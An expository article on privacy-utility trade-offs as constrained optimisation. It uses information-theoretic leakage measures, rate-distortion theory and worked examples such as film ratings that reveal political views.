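# Privacy-utility trade-offs as constrained optimisation: minimising utility loss under a bound on information leakage

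## Private data, useful data and a noisy release

The privacy-utility trade-off arises when someone wants to release useful data that are statistically related to something they would rather keep private. Examples include medical records, location traces, purchase histories and film ratings. The holder can withhold everything, which protects the private information completely but helps nobody, release everything, which keeps the data fully useful but protects nothing, or choose one of many partial, blurred or randomly altered releases. Choosing among them is an optimisation problem in which the holder looks for the release that loses the least usefulness while keeping the amount it reveals about the private information under a set bound. The tools for stating this problem come from optimisation theory and from information theory, the mathematical study of uncertainty and communication.

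### Ratings that reveal politics

A viewer rates programmes on a streaming service so that it can recommend others. The viewer is happy to share the ratings but wants to keep their political views private, and the ratings carry information about those views. *Managing your Private and Public Data* (Salamatian, Zhang and colleagues, 2014) reports a survey of 1,218 people in the United States in the autumn of 2012, which asked for their party and for star ratings of whichever of 50 television shows they watched. According to *Privacy Tradeoffs in Predictive Analytics* (2014), work by the same group showed that ratings of a person's five most-watched shows are enough to infer political views with confidence above 71%. That is a modest improvement on always guessing "Democrat", which would have been right 61% of the time because 744 of the 1,218 were Democrats. Ratings can reveal much more about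 some people than they do on average. *How To Break Anonymity of the Netflix Prize Dataset* describes one subscriber whose political orientation was obvious from strong opinions about "Fahrenheit 9/11" and a documentary on Noam Chomsky.

An attacker needs no special access to infer a private attribute. In the usual attack, as *RAID* (2025) describes it, the attacker collects profiles of users who have disclosed the attribute, trains a classifier on them, and applies it to everyone else.

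Some notation makes the situation precise. A random variable is a quantity whose possible values come with probabilities.

- The **private data**, S, are what the release should not reveal. Here S is the viewer's party.
- The **useful data**, Y, are what the recipient wants to know. Here Y is the viewer's true ratings.
- The **observed data**, W, are what the releasing software has to work with.
- The **release**, Z, is what the recipient actually gets.
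- The **mechanism**, written P(Z|W), is a randomised rule that turns W into Z. It gives, for each value of W, the probability of each possible release.

*Privacy-Utility Tradeoffs under Constrained Data Release Mechanisms* (Wang, Basciftci and Ishwar, 2017) uses this general setting, with X for the private data. It singles out three possibilities for W. The first is full data, W = (S, Y), as with an app that knows both the viewer's party and the ratings. The second is W = Y, as with a set-top box that records only ratings. The third is W = S, where the useful quantity is hidden and can only be estimated from the sensitive data. For example, a clinic holds a patient's confidential test results, and an outside researcher wants to know about an undiagnosed condition. W may also be a noisy version of any of these. In every case, the mechanism generates Z from W and its own randomness, so Z depends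 on S and Y only through W.

All the calculations below use a two-valued example. Let S be the viewer's party, 0 or 1, with both equally common. Let Y be 1 if the viewer liked a certain film and 0 if not, and suppose that Y matches S for 80% of the viewers in each party. The app observes W = Y. Before reporting, it tosses two fair coins and, if both land heads, sends the opposite of the true answer. The report Z is therefore wrong about the film a quarter of the time. A service that guesses party from Z is right with probability 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65, compared with 0.8 if the app reported Y without noise.

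The coin tosses matter because if the app reversed every answer, a service that knew the rule could reverse them back. A rule protects nothing if the recipient can undo it, but a fixed rule can still protect some information by merging or deleting values.

### Why encryption does not settle it

Encryption keeps a message from people who lack the key, but the streaming service needs the key because it has to read the ratings to use them. Once it has decrypted them, it can also infer a viewer's political party from them. *An Information-theoretic Approach to Privacy* (Sankar, Rajagopalan and Poor, 2010) distinguishes secrecy from privacy. In a secrecy problem, each item is clearly either secret or public, and the task is to keep the secret items from outsiders. In a privacy problem, the same item informs the legitimate user and reveals something about the person behind it, so every user is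 also a potential adversary.

Cryptographic methods can compute on data without exposing the inputs, and they can be enough when the recipient needs to learn nothing. The trade-off arises when the recipient must learn something that correlates with the private data S.

Du Pin Calmon and Fawaz (2012), in *Privacy Against Statistical Inference*, assume an "honest but curious" recipient, which follows the rules of the exchange but tries to infer S from whatever it receives, with unlimited computing power. The recipient also knows the mechanism and the joint distribution of S and Y, which gives the probability of every combination of party and rating. The protection therefore depends on the mechanism's coin tosses, which the recipient does not observe, rather than on keeping the mechanism secret. Duan, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Privacy-Utility Trade-Offs Against Limited Adversaries*, regard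 this as a worst case that may be too cautious in practice, since a real service may have a biased picture of how politics and viewing are related.

### Measuring uncertainty and leakage

**Entropy** measures how uncertain a random variable is:

H(S) = −Σ P(s) log P(s),

where the sum runs over the possible values s. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit; natural logarithms give nats, and one bit is about 0.693 nats. For a variable with two values, of probabilities p and 1−p, the entropy depends on p alone and has its own symbol, the **binary entropy function**:

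h(p) = −p log p − (1−p) log(1−p).

The binary entropy h(p) is 0 at p = 0 and p = 1, where the outcome is certain, and peaks at 1 bit at p = ½. It is symmetric about p = ½, so h(0.2) = h(0.8) = 0.722 bits. In the example, H(S) = h(½) = 1 bit.

Polyanskiy and Wu (2023), in *Information Theory*, explain the entropy formula with the game of twenty questions. Suppose a hidden letter is a, b, c or d with probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛ and ⅛. Asking "is it a?", then "is it b?", then "is it c?" takes 1.75 yes-or-no questions on average, which equals the entropy H in bits. In general, the best strategy needs between H and H + 1 questions on average.

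**Conditional entropy** is the uncertainty about S that remains, on average, once Z is known:

H(S|Z) = Σ P(z) H(S|Z=z).

After an honest report of the film rating, the service is 80% sure of the party, which leaves h(0.2) = 0.722 bits of uncertainty. After the noisy report, it is 65% sure, which leaves h(0.35) = 0.934 bits.

**Mutual information** is the difference between the uncertainty before and after:

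I(S;Z) = H(S) − H(S|Z).

The honest report leaks 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits about the viewer's party, and the noisy one leaks 1 − 0.934 = 0.066 bits. Mutual information is never negative, and it is zero exactly when Z is statistically independent of S, a condition called **perfect privacy**. The app in the example can achieve this by reversing the answer with probability ½, but then the report also carries no information about the film.

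I(S;Z) can serve as the measure of **leakage**, or how much Z reveals about S, because it measures how much the release helps the service predict S. Suppose the service must assign a probability to each party and incurs a penalty of −log q, where q is the probability it gave to the true one. du Pin Calmon and Fawaz show that its lowest expected penalty is H(S) before the release and H(S|Z) after it, so the release lowers this penalty by exactly I(S;Z). Other penalties lead to other measures of leakage.

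The word "average" in these definitions hides something. Suppose three quarters of viewers belong to one party, so that the initial uncertainty is h(0.25) = 0.811 bits. A release then divides the viewers into equal halves, one made up entirely of that party and the other evenly mixed. For viewers in the mixed half the uncertainty has gone up, to 1 bit. For the rest it has gone to zero. The mutual information is 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits, a modest-looking number for a release that exposes half the population completely. (Polyanskiy and Wu use the same arithmetic to show that conditioning reduces entropy only on average.)

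Two further quantities compare probability distributions directly. The **Kullback-Leibler divergence** from P to Q is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x)/Q(x)].

The Kullback–Leibler divergence D(P‖Q) is the extra penalty, under the same logarithmic rule, for believing Q when the truth is P. If P is the service's belief about party after an honest report, (0.8, 0.2), and Q is its belief beforehand, (0.5, 0.5), then D(P‖Q) = 0.8 log 1.6 + 0.2 log 0.4 = 0.278 bits. This equals the mutual information found above because I(S;Z) is the average, over releases, of the divergence from the updated belief to the original one. The order of the arguments matters, since swapping them here gives 0.322 bits. The divergence is infinite whenever Q rules out something that P allows. For example, it is 1 bit if P is a coin that always lands heads and Q is a fair coin, but infinite if the two are swapped.

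**Total variation distance** is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, and it has a simple formula too:

TV(P,Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|.

For two-valued variables, the total variation distance (TV) is the gap between the two probabilities. Among viewers of one party 80% liked the film, and among viewers of the other 20% did, so the honest reports of the two groups are 0.6 apart. The noisy reports say "liked" 65% and 35% of the time, a distance of 0.3. Unlike the divergence, this distance is symmetric and never exceeds 1. It also limits how well anyone can guess a viewer's group from their report. For any guessing rule, the two error rates (taking the first group for the second, and the reverse) add up to at least 1 − TV, and the best rule attains that. For the noisy reports the minimum is 0.7, or 35% errors on each side.

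### Processing cannot add information

Three variables form a **Markov chain**, written S → Y → Z, when Z depends on S only through Y: given Y, knowing S as well would not help anyone predict Z. The **data-processing inequality** states that along such a chain information can only be lost:

if S → Y → Z, then I(S;Z) ≤ I(S;Y) and I(S;Z) ≤ I(Y;Z).

In the example, I(S;Z) is 0.066 bits. The true rating carries 0.278 bits about party, and the report carries 1 − h(0.25) = 0.189 bits about the rating, so both inequalities hold by a wide margin. Likewise, passing two distributions through the same mechanism cannot increase their divergence or their total variation distance. In the example, the total variation distance between the parties' distributions fell from 0.6 to 0.3.

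The most valuable consequence for privacy is that nothing the service computes from Z alone after the release can reveal more about S than Z already did, whatever algorithm or hardware it uses. This is because S → Z → (result) is again a Markov chain. Wang and colleagues treat this property as a requirement for any reasonable measure of leakage.

The guarantee holds only if the chain does. If a service combines Z with a second source correlated with S, such as a list of campaign donors, it is no longer processing Z alone, and the inequality does not limit what it learns from the combination. The chain S → Y → Z can also fail when the mechanism observes S as well as Y. The mechanism could then in principle publish S outright, and the leakage could exceed I(S;Y). The chain S → W → Z holds in every case, where W is the data the mechanism observes, so no release can reveal more about S than W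 contains.

### The vocabulary of optimisation

An optimisation problem has a variable to choose, an **objective** to minimise, and **constraints** that the choice must satisfy. Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Convex Optimization*, call a choice feasible if it satisfies all the constraints, and a problem infeasible if it has no feasible choice. The **feasible set** is the set of all feasible choices.

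In the film example, the variable is δ, the probability that the app reverses the true answer. The objective is to minimise **utility loss**, a number for how much worse Z serves the recipient than the unprotected data would. A natural measure here is the fraction of wrong reports, which is δ. This is a simple example of **distortion**, a utility loss computed from a penalty d(y,z) for receiving z when the truth is y. The constraint is that the total variation distance between the two parties' reports is at most 0.3. That distance is 0.6 × |1 − 2δ|, so the feasible set runs from δ = 0.25 to δ = 0.75, and the best choice is 0.25, the two-coin rule. If the service also required at most 20% wrong reports, the problem would be infeasible because no δ would meet both constraints.

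A set is **convex** if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The set of all mechanisms is convex, because tossing a coin to decide which of two mechanisms to run is itself a mechanism. A function is convex if its value at a mixture of two points is never more than the same mixture of its values at those points. Leakage measured by mutual information is a convex function of the mechanism. For example, never reversing the answer and always reversing it each leak 0.278 bits, but choosing between them by a hidden coin toss reverses the answer with probability δ = ½ and leaks nothing.

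When the objective and the feasible set are both convex, a choice that no small change can improve is the best choice overall, and standard software finds it reliably. Without convexity, Boyd and Vandenberghe explain, one can search locally without knowing how far the answer is from the best, or search globally with computation time that in the worst case grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Even a simple-looking requirement can make the feasible set non-convex. For example, requiring Z to carry at least 0.189 bits about Y allows values of δ up to 0.25 and from 0.75 upwards, but none in between.

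A **Lagrange multiplier** is a price on breaking a constraint. Instead of forbidding a total variation distance above 0.3, one adds the excess to the objective, multiplied by a price λ, and minimises

δ + λ × [0.6 × (1 − 2δ) − 0.3]

over δ between 0 and ½. If λ is below 5/6, privacy is cheap to give up and the minimum is at δ = 0, with no noise at all. If λ is above 5/6, the minimum is at δ = ½ and the report is pure noise. At λ = 5/6 the total is 0.25 whatever δ is, which is the answer to the original problem. The price also gives the value of a looser bound: raising the limit from 0.30 to 0.36 lets δ fall from 0.25 to 0.20, and that saving of 0.05 is 5/6 of the 0.06 conceded. Apart from a constant, the expression is a **weighted sum** of leakage and utility loss. The example also exposes a weakness of the weighted form. When the trade between the two is a straight line, as it is here, no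 choice of weights picks out δ = 0.25 as the only minimum, whereas the constraint does so at once.

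## Minimising utility loss under a leakage bound

The film example left one number to choose, the probability of reversing an answer. In general the holder chooses a whole table of probabilities P(Z|W), and the problem is

U(ε) = min E[d(Y,Z)] over all P(Z|W), subject to I(S;Z) ≤ ε.

Here E[d(Y,Z)] is the distortion averaged over the data and the mechanism's randomness, ε is the bound on leakage, and U(ε) is the smallest utility loss that any mechanism can achieve within the bound. The graph of U is the trade-off curve. Other measures of utility loss or leakage are possible. For instance, in *On the Privacy-Utility Trade-off With and Without Direct Access*, Zamani, Oechtering and Skoglund (2022) maximise I(Y;Z), the information the release carries about the useful data, under the same bound on I(S;Z).

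### The mirror-image problem

Much of the literature turns the problem round. du Pin Calmon and Fawaz and Wang and colleagues fix a budget δ for the utility loss and minimise leakage:

L(δ) = min I(S;Z) over all P(Z|W), subject to E[d(Y,Z)] ≤ δ.

A leakage bound is always feasible because a constant release leaks nothing, but a budget for utility loss may not be feasible. Duan and colleagues make every loss budget feasible by assuming that the mechanism can release any value of the useful data Y unchanged. A mechanism without access to Y cannot do this.

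The two problems usually trace the same curve, and Aravkin, Burke and Friedlander (2012) give the exact condition in *Variational properties of value functions*. Suppose every best mechanism at bound ε leaks exactly ε, and let δ = U(ε) be their loss. Then L(δ) = ε, and the same mechanisms solve both problems. To see this, note that each of these mechanisms has loss δ and leakage ε, so L(δ) is at most ε. If another mechanism had loss at most δ and leakage below ε, it would also be a best mechanism at bound ε, which contradicts the assumption that all such mechanisms leak exactly ε. The argument does not require convexity.

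The condition fails where the curve is flat. In the film example, suppose the app may leak up to 0.5 bits. The honest report leaks only 0.278 bits and loses no utility, so U(0.5) = 0. Minimising leakage at zero loss then gives 0.278 bits rather than the original bound of 0.5.

The equivalence is useful because one problem is sometimes easier to solve than the other. Du Pin Calmon and Fawaz also study a stricter leakage measure, based on the single most revealing release. To find the least leakage of this kind within a distortion budget, they solve for the least distortion at a given leakage bound, then search over bounds until the distortion matches the budget. *A perturbation view of level-set methods for convex optimization* (2020) points out that methods of this type depend on the constraint being active.

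### Why the problem is convex

Suppose we choose between two mechanisms at random, independently of the data, picking the first with probability θ. The resulting mechanism's table of probabilities is the average of the two original tables, weighted by θ and 1 − θ.

Average distortion is linear in the mechanism. If a mechanism mixes two others with weights θ and 1−θ, the probability of each pair (y,z) is the weighted average of its probabilities under the two, so the average distortion is θ times the first distortion plus (1−θ) times the second.

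For leakage, imagine first that the recipient sees the coin as well as Z. The coin alone carries no information about S, so the recipient learns θI₁ + (1−θ)I₂ bits on average, where I₁ and I₂ are the leakages of the two mechanisms. Now hide the coin. The recipient holds only part of what they held before, and by the data-processing inequality cannot know more about S. Hence

I(S;Z) ≤ θI₁ + (1−θ)I₂,

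so leakage is convex in the mechanism. A linear objective and a convex constraint make a convex problem, and the argument is the same whatever W contains. du Pin Calmon and Fawaz prove convexity by algebra instead: mutual information is a sum of terms of the form x log(x/t), each convex in x and t together, and both x and t are linear in the mechanism. Since average distortion is linear, *From the Information Bottleneck to the Privacy Funnel* (2014) notes, any other convex leakage measure would do as well. The loss is less forgiving: a cap on H(Y|Z) is the same as a floor on I(Y;Z), which already made the feasible set non-convex in the film example.

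The curve U is convex. Using the same coin to choose between the best mechanisms for two leakage bounds gives a mechanism that meets the averaged bound and has the averaged loss, and the best mechanism at that bound does at least as well. Once a convex curve goes flat, it never falls again, so the leakage constraint is active until U reaches its minimum. The two problems therefore agree everywhere except on the final flat stretch.

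### What the mechanism can see

The best attainable loss also depends on W. Let S be a fair bit, let Y equal S with probability 0.9, and let the loss be the error rate Pr(Z≠Y). Wang and colleagues derive the curves for variables with any number of values, but the derivation is short when each variable has only two.

Write q for Pr(Z≠S). Once Z is known, learning S amounts to learning whether Z and S disagree, so H(S|Z) cannot exceed h(q), the uncertainty about disagreement. Since H(S) = 1,

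I(S;Z) ≥ 1 − h(q),

with equality when disagreement is independent of Z, as it is for all the symmetric rules below. The right-hand side falls as q rises towards ½. A mechanism that wants to leak little should therefore push q as close to ½ as its error budget δ permits.

Z can differ from S only if Y differs from S or Z differs from Y, so q is at most 0.1 + δ. A mechanism that sees both S and Y can reach this limit by leaving Y unchanged when it differs from S and flipping it with probability δ/0.9 when they agree. Every error then adds to the disagreement with S. At δ = 0.11, q is 0.21 and the leakage is 1 − h(0.21) = 0.26 bits. Leakage reaches zero at δ = 0.4, where q = ½.

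When the mechanism has access only to Y, it cannot select cases by whether Y matches S, so a tenth of its reversals change a Y that differed from S back to S. The report differs from S when an unreversed Y differed from S or a reversed Y matched it, so the probability of disagreement is q = 0.1(1−δ) + 0.9δ = 0.1 + 0.8δ. At δ = 0.11, q is 0.188 and the leakage is 1 − h(0.188) = 0.30 bits. The leakage reaches zero only at δ = 0.5, when the report is independent of Y.

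A mechanism that sees only S has to guess Y from it. By the same reasoning with the roles exchanged, its error rate is 0.1 + 0.8q, so it can't go below 10%. With an error limit of 11%, q = 0.01/0.8 = 0.0125 and the leakage is 1 − h(0.0125) = 0.90 bits. Publishing the true Y, without error, would leak only 1 − h(0.1) = 0.53 bits.

| Mechanism sees | Largest q at error δ | Least leakage at 11% error | Least error at 0.26 bits | Least error at zero leakage |
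|---|---|---|---|---|
| S and Y | 0.1 + δ | 0.26 bits | 11% | 40% |
| Y only | 0.1 + 0.8δ | 0.30 bits | 14% | 50% |
| S only | (δ − 0.1)/0.8 | 0.90 bits | 27% | 50% |

The ranking is general for mutual information. A mechanism that sees both variables can ignore one, so it never does worse. That seeing only Y is at least as good as seeing only S is less obvious, and Wang and colleagues prove it by construction. Take any mechanism that works from S. Given Y instead, draw a fake private value from the distribution P(S|Y) and feed it to that mechanism, calling the result Z′. The pair (Y,Z′) has the same distribution as (Y,Z), so the loss is the same, and two applications of the data-processing inequality give

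I(S;Z′) ≤ I(Y;Z′) = I(Y;Z) ≤ I(S;Z).

The proof requires a leakage measure under which a release made from Y alone reveals no more about S than about Y. Wang and colleagues show that some well-known measures, including differential privacy, lack this property, so their theorem does not cover them.

Access to S adds nothing when S and Y share a part that can be computed from either one alone, and are independent given that part. For example, suppose the private data are a person's district and income, the useful data are district and taste in films, and income is independent of taste within each district. A mechanism that sees only Y then does as well as one that sees both S and Y, for any distortion. Wang and colleagues prove that when the condition fails, full access strictly helps for at least one utility loss. The loss in their proof is contrived, since it equals 1 for a single joint distribution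 of Y and Z and 2 for all others. For the correlated bits, which fail the condition, an ordinary error rate is enough to show the gap.

A mechanism that sees only Y does best by reversing it with probability δ, however strongly S and Y are correlated. Using both variables requires more knowledge, because the best rule then depends on the strength of the correlation, described here by the figure 0.9. A data holder who has that figure wrong will miss the optimum.

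### Prices and weighted sums

The Lagrangian form drops the constraint and charges for leakage:

minimise E[d(Y,Z)] + λ(I(S;Z) − ε).

In a convex problem with ε above zero, the constrained solution also minimises this sum for some λ. As in the film example, λ is the exchange rate between leakage and loss, and here it equals the downward slope of U at ε. In the correlated-bit example with only Y visible, the rate follows from the formula 1 − h(0.1 + 0.8δ). Allowing another thousandth of a bit of leakage reduces error by about 0.06 percentage points when error is 11%, and by about 0.27 points when it is 40%. The rate grows without limit as leakage approaches zero, so no finite λ gives perfect privacy here, although the constraint ε = 0 does.

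Engineers often start from the weighted sum and adjust the weight to set the trade-off. *Distributed Deep Variational Approach for Privacy-preserving Data Release* (2026) minimises leakage plus β times the remaining uncertainty about the useful data. A small β favours privacy and a large one favours utility. Tripathy, Wang and Ishwar (2017), in *Privacy-Preserving Adversarial Networks*, train one neural network to produce releases and another to infer S from them, and vary a weight on distortion to obtain different points on the trade-off curve.

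However, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, stress that a weight sets the rate at which one objective is traded for another, and the resulting level has to be discovered. In their example, removing half of a neural network's parameters took seven complete training runs with different weights. They add that lowering a weight relaxes a requirement but looks like routine tuning, whereas anyone can see when a stated bound has changed.

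Some points are out of reach for any weight. Plot leakage against utility loss and mark every pair that some mechanism attains. Pairs with the same weighted total lie on a straight line, and minimising the total slides this line towards the origin until it only just touches the marked region. A line can touch the region's outer corners and bulges but never the bottom of a dent. A weighted sum therefore finds only points on the boundary of the convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains the region. (On a straight edge, as in the film example, it touches everywhere at once. *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* (2018) describes the same behaviour in a related compression problem.)

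Ramirez and colleagues give the example of minimising cos x subject to sin x ≤ ε, for x between 0 and π/2. The attainable pairs form a quarter circle that bulges away from the origin. Minimising a weighted sum of the two therefore selects one end of the curve for every weight other than 1, and at weight 1 the two ends tie. Even the correct Lagrange multiplier fails to recover the constrained solution. When the target is a specific distortion budget, Tripathy and colleagues get around this by adding a heavily weighted penalty on the square of any excess over the budget.

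Randomising between mechanisms makes the trade-off curve convex when leakage and utility loss are both averages. Suppose the correlated-bit mechanism takes only Y as input and may not randomise. Its useful options are to publish Y, which leaks 0.53 bits, or to publish a constant, which is wrong half the time. Under a bound of 0.3 bits, only the constant is allowed, so the error is 50%. If the mechanism may choose between the two options at random, and the output reveals which one was used, it can publish Y 56% of the time and reduce the error to 22%. Flipping Y at random without revealing when it was flipped reduces the error further, to about 11%.

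This can fail with worst-case measures. Let Y and S be the same variable, which takes ten equally likely values, and measure leakage by the largest ratio between the probabilities of the same release under two private values. Differential privacy bounds the natural logarithm of this ratio by ε. The probability that Z = z when the true value is z is then at most e^ε times its probability under each of the nine other values. Adding these inequalities shows that the error rate is at least 9/(9 + e^ε), and a mechanism that spreads its errors evenly over the nine wrong values attains this bound.

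The least error is 90% at ε = 0 and 50% at ε = 2.20, a likelihood ratio of 9. Choosing between these two mechanisms with a fair coin gives 70% error, but the combined mechanism has ε = 1.35, above the average of 1.10. If it also reveals the result of the toss, ε rises to 2.20. The best mechanism with ε = 1.10 has an error of 75%, so the curve of least error against ε lies above the straight line joining the first two results and is not convex. The tangent from the point at ε = 0 touches the curve at about ε = 3.2, so minimising a weighted sum of ε and error rate never selects an ε between these values.

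The constrained problem avoids this difficulty because, for any fixed ε, the privacy conditions are linear in the mechanism. Rescaling the leakage also does not change the constrained problem, since "ε at most 1.10" and "ratio at most 3" are the same requirement. Rescaling does affect the weighted sum, which can reach all of this curve if leakage is measured by the ratio instead of its logarithm, because the curve is then convex.

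### Can one exchange rate cover both?

A multiplier converts bits of leakage into percentage points of error. Li and Li (2009), however, argue in *On the Tradeoff Between Privacy and Utility in Data Publishing* that privacy and utility should not be compared directly. They were responding to an evaluation that scored both on one scale and concluded that even small gains in privacy destroy nearly all of the data's value for data mining.

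Li and Li argue that privacy has to hold for each individual separately and should be measured by the worst case, while utility accumulates over a population. Suppose published data show that half the people living near a small town have cancer. Residents may find insurance harder to get, but investigators can look for a source of pollution, and people who were never in the data benefit. If the data instead place one person in a group of two records, one of which shows cancer, the probability is again 50%, but that person is exposed and researchers learn nothing useful. Li and Li also cite the search logs that AOL published, from which reporters identified a single user. AOL withdrew the data and dismissed two employees. They add that a false inference can still harm the person it concerns, whereas only correct findings are useful for research.

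Average leakage does not distinguish between revealing a few people's secrets completely and revealing a little about everyone's. Suppose each person has a secret bit S, equally likely to be 0 or 1. One mechanism publishes S for a random 1% of people and nothing for the rest. Another adds so much noise to everyone's S that a guess is right about 56% of the time. Both leak 0.01 bits per person on average, so a weighted sum of utility loss and average leakage penalises their leakage equally.

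Minimising utility loss under a leakage bound doesn't require converting loss and leakage into a common unit, so the two can be measured in different ways. For example, the bound can apply to the worst case over individuals while the objective averages loss over the population. Differential privacy already works this way. *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (2025) explains that the privacy guarantee must hold for every distribution of the data, while utility is an average over the data. Similarly, Zamani and colleagues study bounds that apply separately to each possible release.

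This answers Li and Li only if the leakage bound uses a worst-case measure. A bound of 0.01 bits on I(S;Z) allows both mechanisms just described, including the one that fully exposes one person in a hundred.

Someone also has to choose ε, and Li and Li complain that the usual practice of fixing a privacy requirement first doesn't help with that choice. They point out that a publisher may accept slightly more privacy loss for a large gain in utility. They borrow the efficient frontier from portfolio theory, plotting privacy loss against utility loss as investors plot risk against return. The publisher can then choose a point based on the desired levels of privacy and utility or on the shape of the curve. Using the shape reintroduces an exchange rate between privacy and utility, but it is a local rate that the publisher can inspect before accepting it.

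Sharma and Amariucai (2020), in *A Practical Approach to Navigating the Tradeoff Between Privacy and Precise Utility*, argue that utility is not always an aggregate. When someone shares data to get a personal service, the utility belongs to that person, just as the privacy does. They also object to limiting only the total utility loss, because a mechanism may lose a lot of utility for a negligible gain in privacy. In the correlated-bits example with only Y visible, the first ten percentage points of error remove 0.21 bits of leakage, while the last ten, from 40% to 50%, remove 0.02. Sharma and Amariucai therefore add a second constraint, that the privacy gained per unit of utility lost must exceed a threshold set by each user.

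## The origin in rate-distortion theory

The mirror-image problem, which minimises I(S;Z) within a distortion budget, differs by one letter from a problem in data compression. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, asked how few bits are enough to store data if the reader will tolerate some errors. For data Y and an average distortion of at most D, the answer is the **rate-distortion function**:

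R(D) = min I(Y;Z) over all P(Z|Y), subject to E[d(Y,Z)] ≤ D.

Compression minimises I(Y;Z), where Z is the reader's reconstruction of Y, because information takes up storage. The privacy problem minimises I(S;Z) instead, because information about S exposes someone.

### What the function means for compression

Suppose a sender has n independent draws of Y. Sender and receiver agree in advance on a **codebook**, a numbered list of M sequences of length n. The sender looks for a sequence close to the data and transmits its number. This takes log₂ M bits, so the **rate** is R = (log₂ M)/n bits per draw. The receiver looks up the number and uses the corresponding sequence as Z.

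Shannon proved in his 1959 coding theorem that R(D) is the exact limit of this procedure. When the rate is above R(D) and n is large enough, some codebook brings the average distortion as close to D as desired, but no codebook of any length keeps it within D when the rate is below R(D).

Take a fair bit, with the error rate as the distortion. Since H(Y) = 1, the mutual information is 1 − H(Y|Z). As with the correlated bits, learning Y once Z is known amounts to learning whether the two disagree. So H(Y|Z) is at most h(D) for any D up to ½. Reversing Y with probability D attains this limit, and therefore

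R(D) = 1 − h(D).

A counting argument gives the same formula. There are 2ⁿ sequences of n bits. One codebook entry can represent only sequences that differ from it in at most nD places, and there are about 2^(n·h(D)) of those. The codebook therefore needs about 2ⁿ/2^(n·h(D)) = 2^(n(1−h(D))) entries to cover every sequence, and identifying one of them takes about 1 − h(D) bits per draw.

At D = 0.11 the rate is half a bit per toss, so a thousand coin tosses fit into about 500 bits with about 110 errors. Storing the first 500 tosses exactly and guessing the rest also takes 500 bits but produces about 250 errors.

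If the bit is itself the secret, so that S = Y, leakage and rate are the same quantity, and the compression formula also gives the least error possible under a leakage bound. A release that leaks at most half a bit about a fair bit must be wrong at least 11% of the time, and flipping the bit with probability 0.11 achieves this minimum. If the bound is a tenth of a bit, the minimum error is about 32%.

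### Yamamoto's second column

When S and Y differ, the formula for R(D) no longer measures privacy, because it counts everything that Z reveals about Y, including harmless information. Shannon (1945), in a report on cipher systems, had already defined the missing measure, **equivocation**, as the uncertainty about a secret that remains for someone who has seen the transmission. In the notation used here, it is the conditional entropy H(S|Z).

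*The application of information theory to privacy in data banks* (Reed, 1973), written for the RAND Corporation, gave a formulation that du Pin Calmon and Fawaz regard as a special case of their own. The later literature took its shape from *A source coding problem for sources with additional outputs to keep secret* (Yamamoto, 1983), which considers a source that produces two correlated streams. The receiver must get one of them within a distortion tolerance, while the sender tries to keep the other as secret as possible from the receiver and from wiretappers.

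*Lossless Secure Source Coding* (2015) illustrates this with a company that pays a bank for a set of data. The company wants to receive the data as accurately as possible, but the law limits how much the transmission may reveal about another database the bank holds.

Yamamoto defined two functions. The first is the greatest equivocation about the secret stream that a sender can achieve at a given distortion, and the second is the lowest rate at which a sender can meet both a distortion limit and an equivocation requirement. Since H(S|Z) = H(S) − I(S;Z) and the mechanism cannot change H(S), maximising equivocation is the same as minimising leakage. The first function therefore equals H(S) minus the least leakage achievable at each distortion, which is the trade-off curve for mutual information.

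### From two streams to databases

Yamamoto's paper attracted little notice in privacy research. In *Utility and Privacy of Data Sources* (2010), Sankar, Rajagopalan and Poor called it "sparsely referenced" and built a theory of databases on it. They developed the theory further in a second paper that year and in a longer one, *Utility-Privacy Tradeoff in Databases* (2011).

Their database has n rows, one per person, and several columns. Each row is an independent draw from the same probability distribution, which the publisher and users both know. The values within a row may be correlated in any way. A column can be public, private or both. For example, every column is both in a census that publishes something about every answer but gives no answer exactly. Yamamoto's case is a table with one public column and one private column.

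Publication works like compression. The publisher draws up a list of M sanitised databases and replaces the real one with an entry from the list. Three numbers describe the result:

- The distortion D limits the average distance per row between the real and the sanitised public columns. This is the utility requirement.
- The equivocation E is the least uncertainty per row that must remain about the private columns, given the published entry and any side information the user holds. This is the privacy requirement.
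- The rate R = (log₂ M)/n measures the precision of the disclosure. Cutting a social security number to its last four digits lowers the precision without adding any noise.

The **rate-distortion-equivocation region** is the set of all triples (R, D, E) that a publisher can achieve when n is large. For users without side information, a triple belongs to the region exactly when some mechanism P(Z|S,Y) for a single row has distortion at most D and satisfies

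R ≥ I(S,Y;Z) and E ≤ H(S|Z).

A publisher who doesn't care about the rate can ignore the first inequality. The greatest equivocation at distortion D is then H(S) − L(D), where L(D) is the solution to the reverse problem of minimising leakage under a bound on distortion. So choosing a method for sanitising a whole database reduces to choosing one table of probabilities for a single row.

### Does the lowest rate give the most privacy?

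In both 2010 papers, Sankar and colleagues concluded that a publisher who reveals as little as the utility requirement allows must also reveal as little as possible about the private columns. In the longer paper, they withdrew this as a general claim. A compression scheme with no privacy requirement doesn't distinguish the part of the public data that carries information about the private columns, and a scheme that protects those columns may need extra bits to describe the harmless part.

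The correlated bits illustrate the gap when both variables are visible and the error limit is 11%. Flipping Y with probability 0.11 regardless of S gives the lowest rate, 0.50 bits, and leaks 0.30 bits. Flipping Y only when it agrees with S cuts the leakage to 0.26 bits but raises the rate to 1 − 0.9 × h(0.11/0.9) = 0.52 bits.

The original claim does hold when every column is both public and private, because rate and leakage are then equal. Sankar and colleagues work out this case for categorical data, measuring distortion as the fraction of changed entries. The best mechanism comes from an older result on compression. It sets a threshold λ, never publishes values with probability below λ, and publishes each of the others with a frequency proportional to its probability minus λ.

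Suppose 60% of people have value A, 35% have B and 5% have C, and the publisher may change 20% of the entries. The threshold is then 0.15. The published table contains about 69% A, 31% B and no C. Whichever value a reader sees for a person, the chance that the true value is C is still 5%, so nobody learns anything about who has C. Sankar and colleagues take this as formal support for census statisticians' long-standing practice of suppressing outliers.

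This protection distorts the data unevenly, which the average does not show. The mechanism changes about 8% of the entries for people with A, 30% for people with B and all of them for people with C. If C is a rare disease, the release meets its utility requirement but is useless to anyone who studies that disease. The privacy requirement is also an average, and Sankar and colleagues concede that it may be inadequate where every individual needs strong anonymity, for example in an HIV database.

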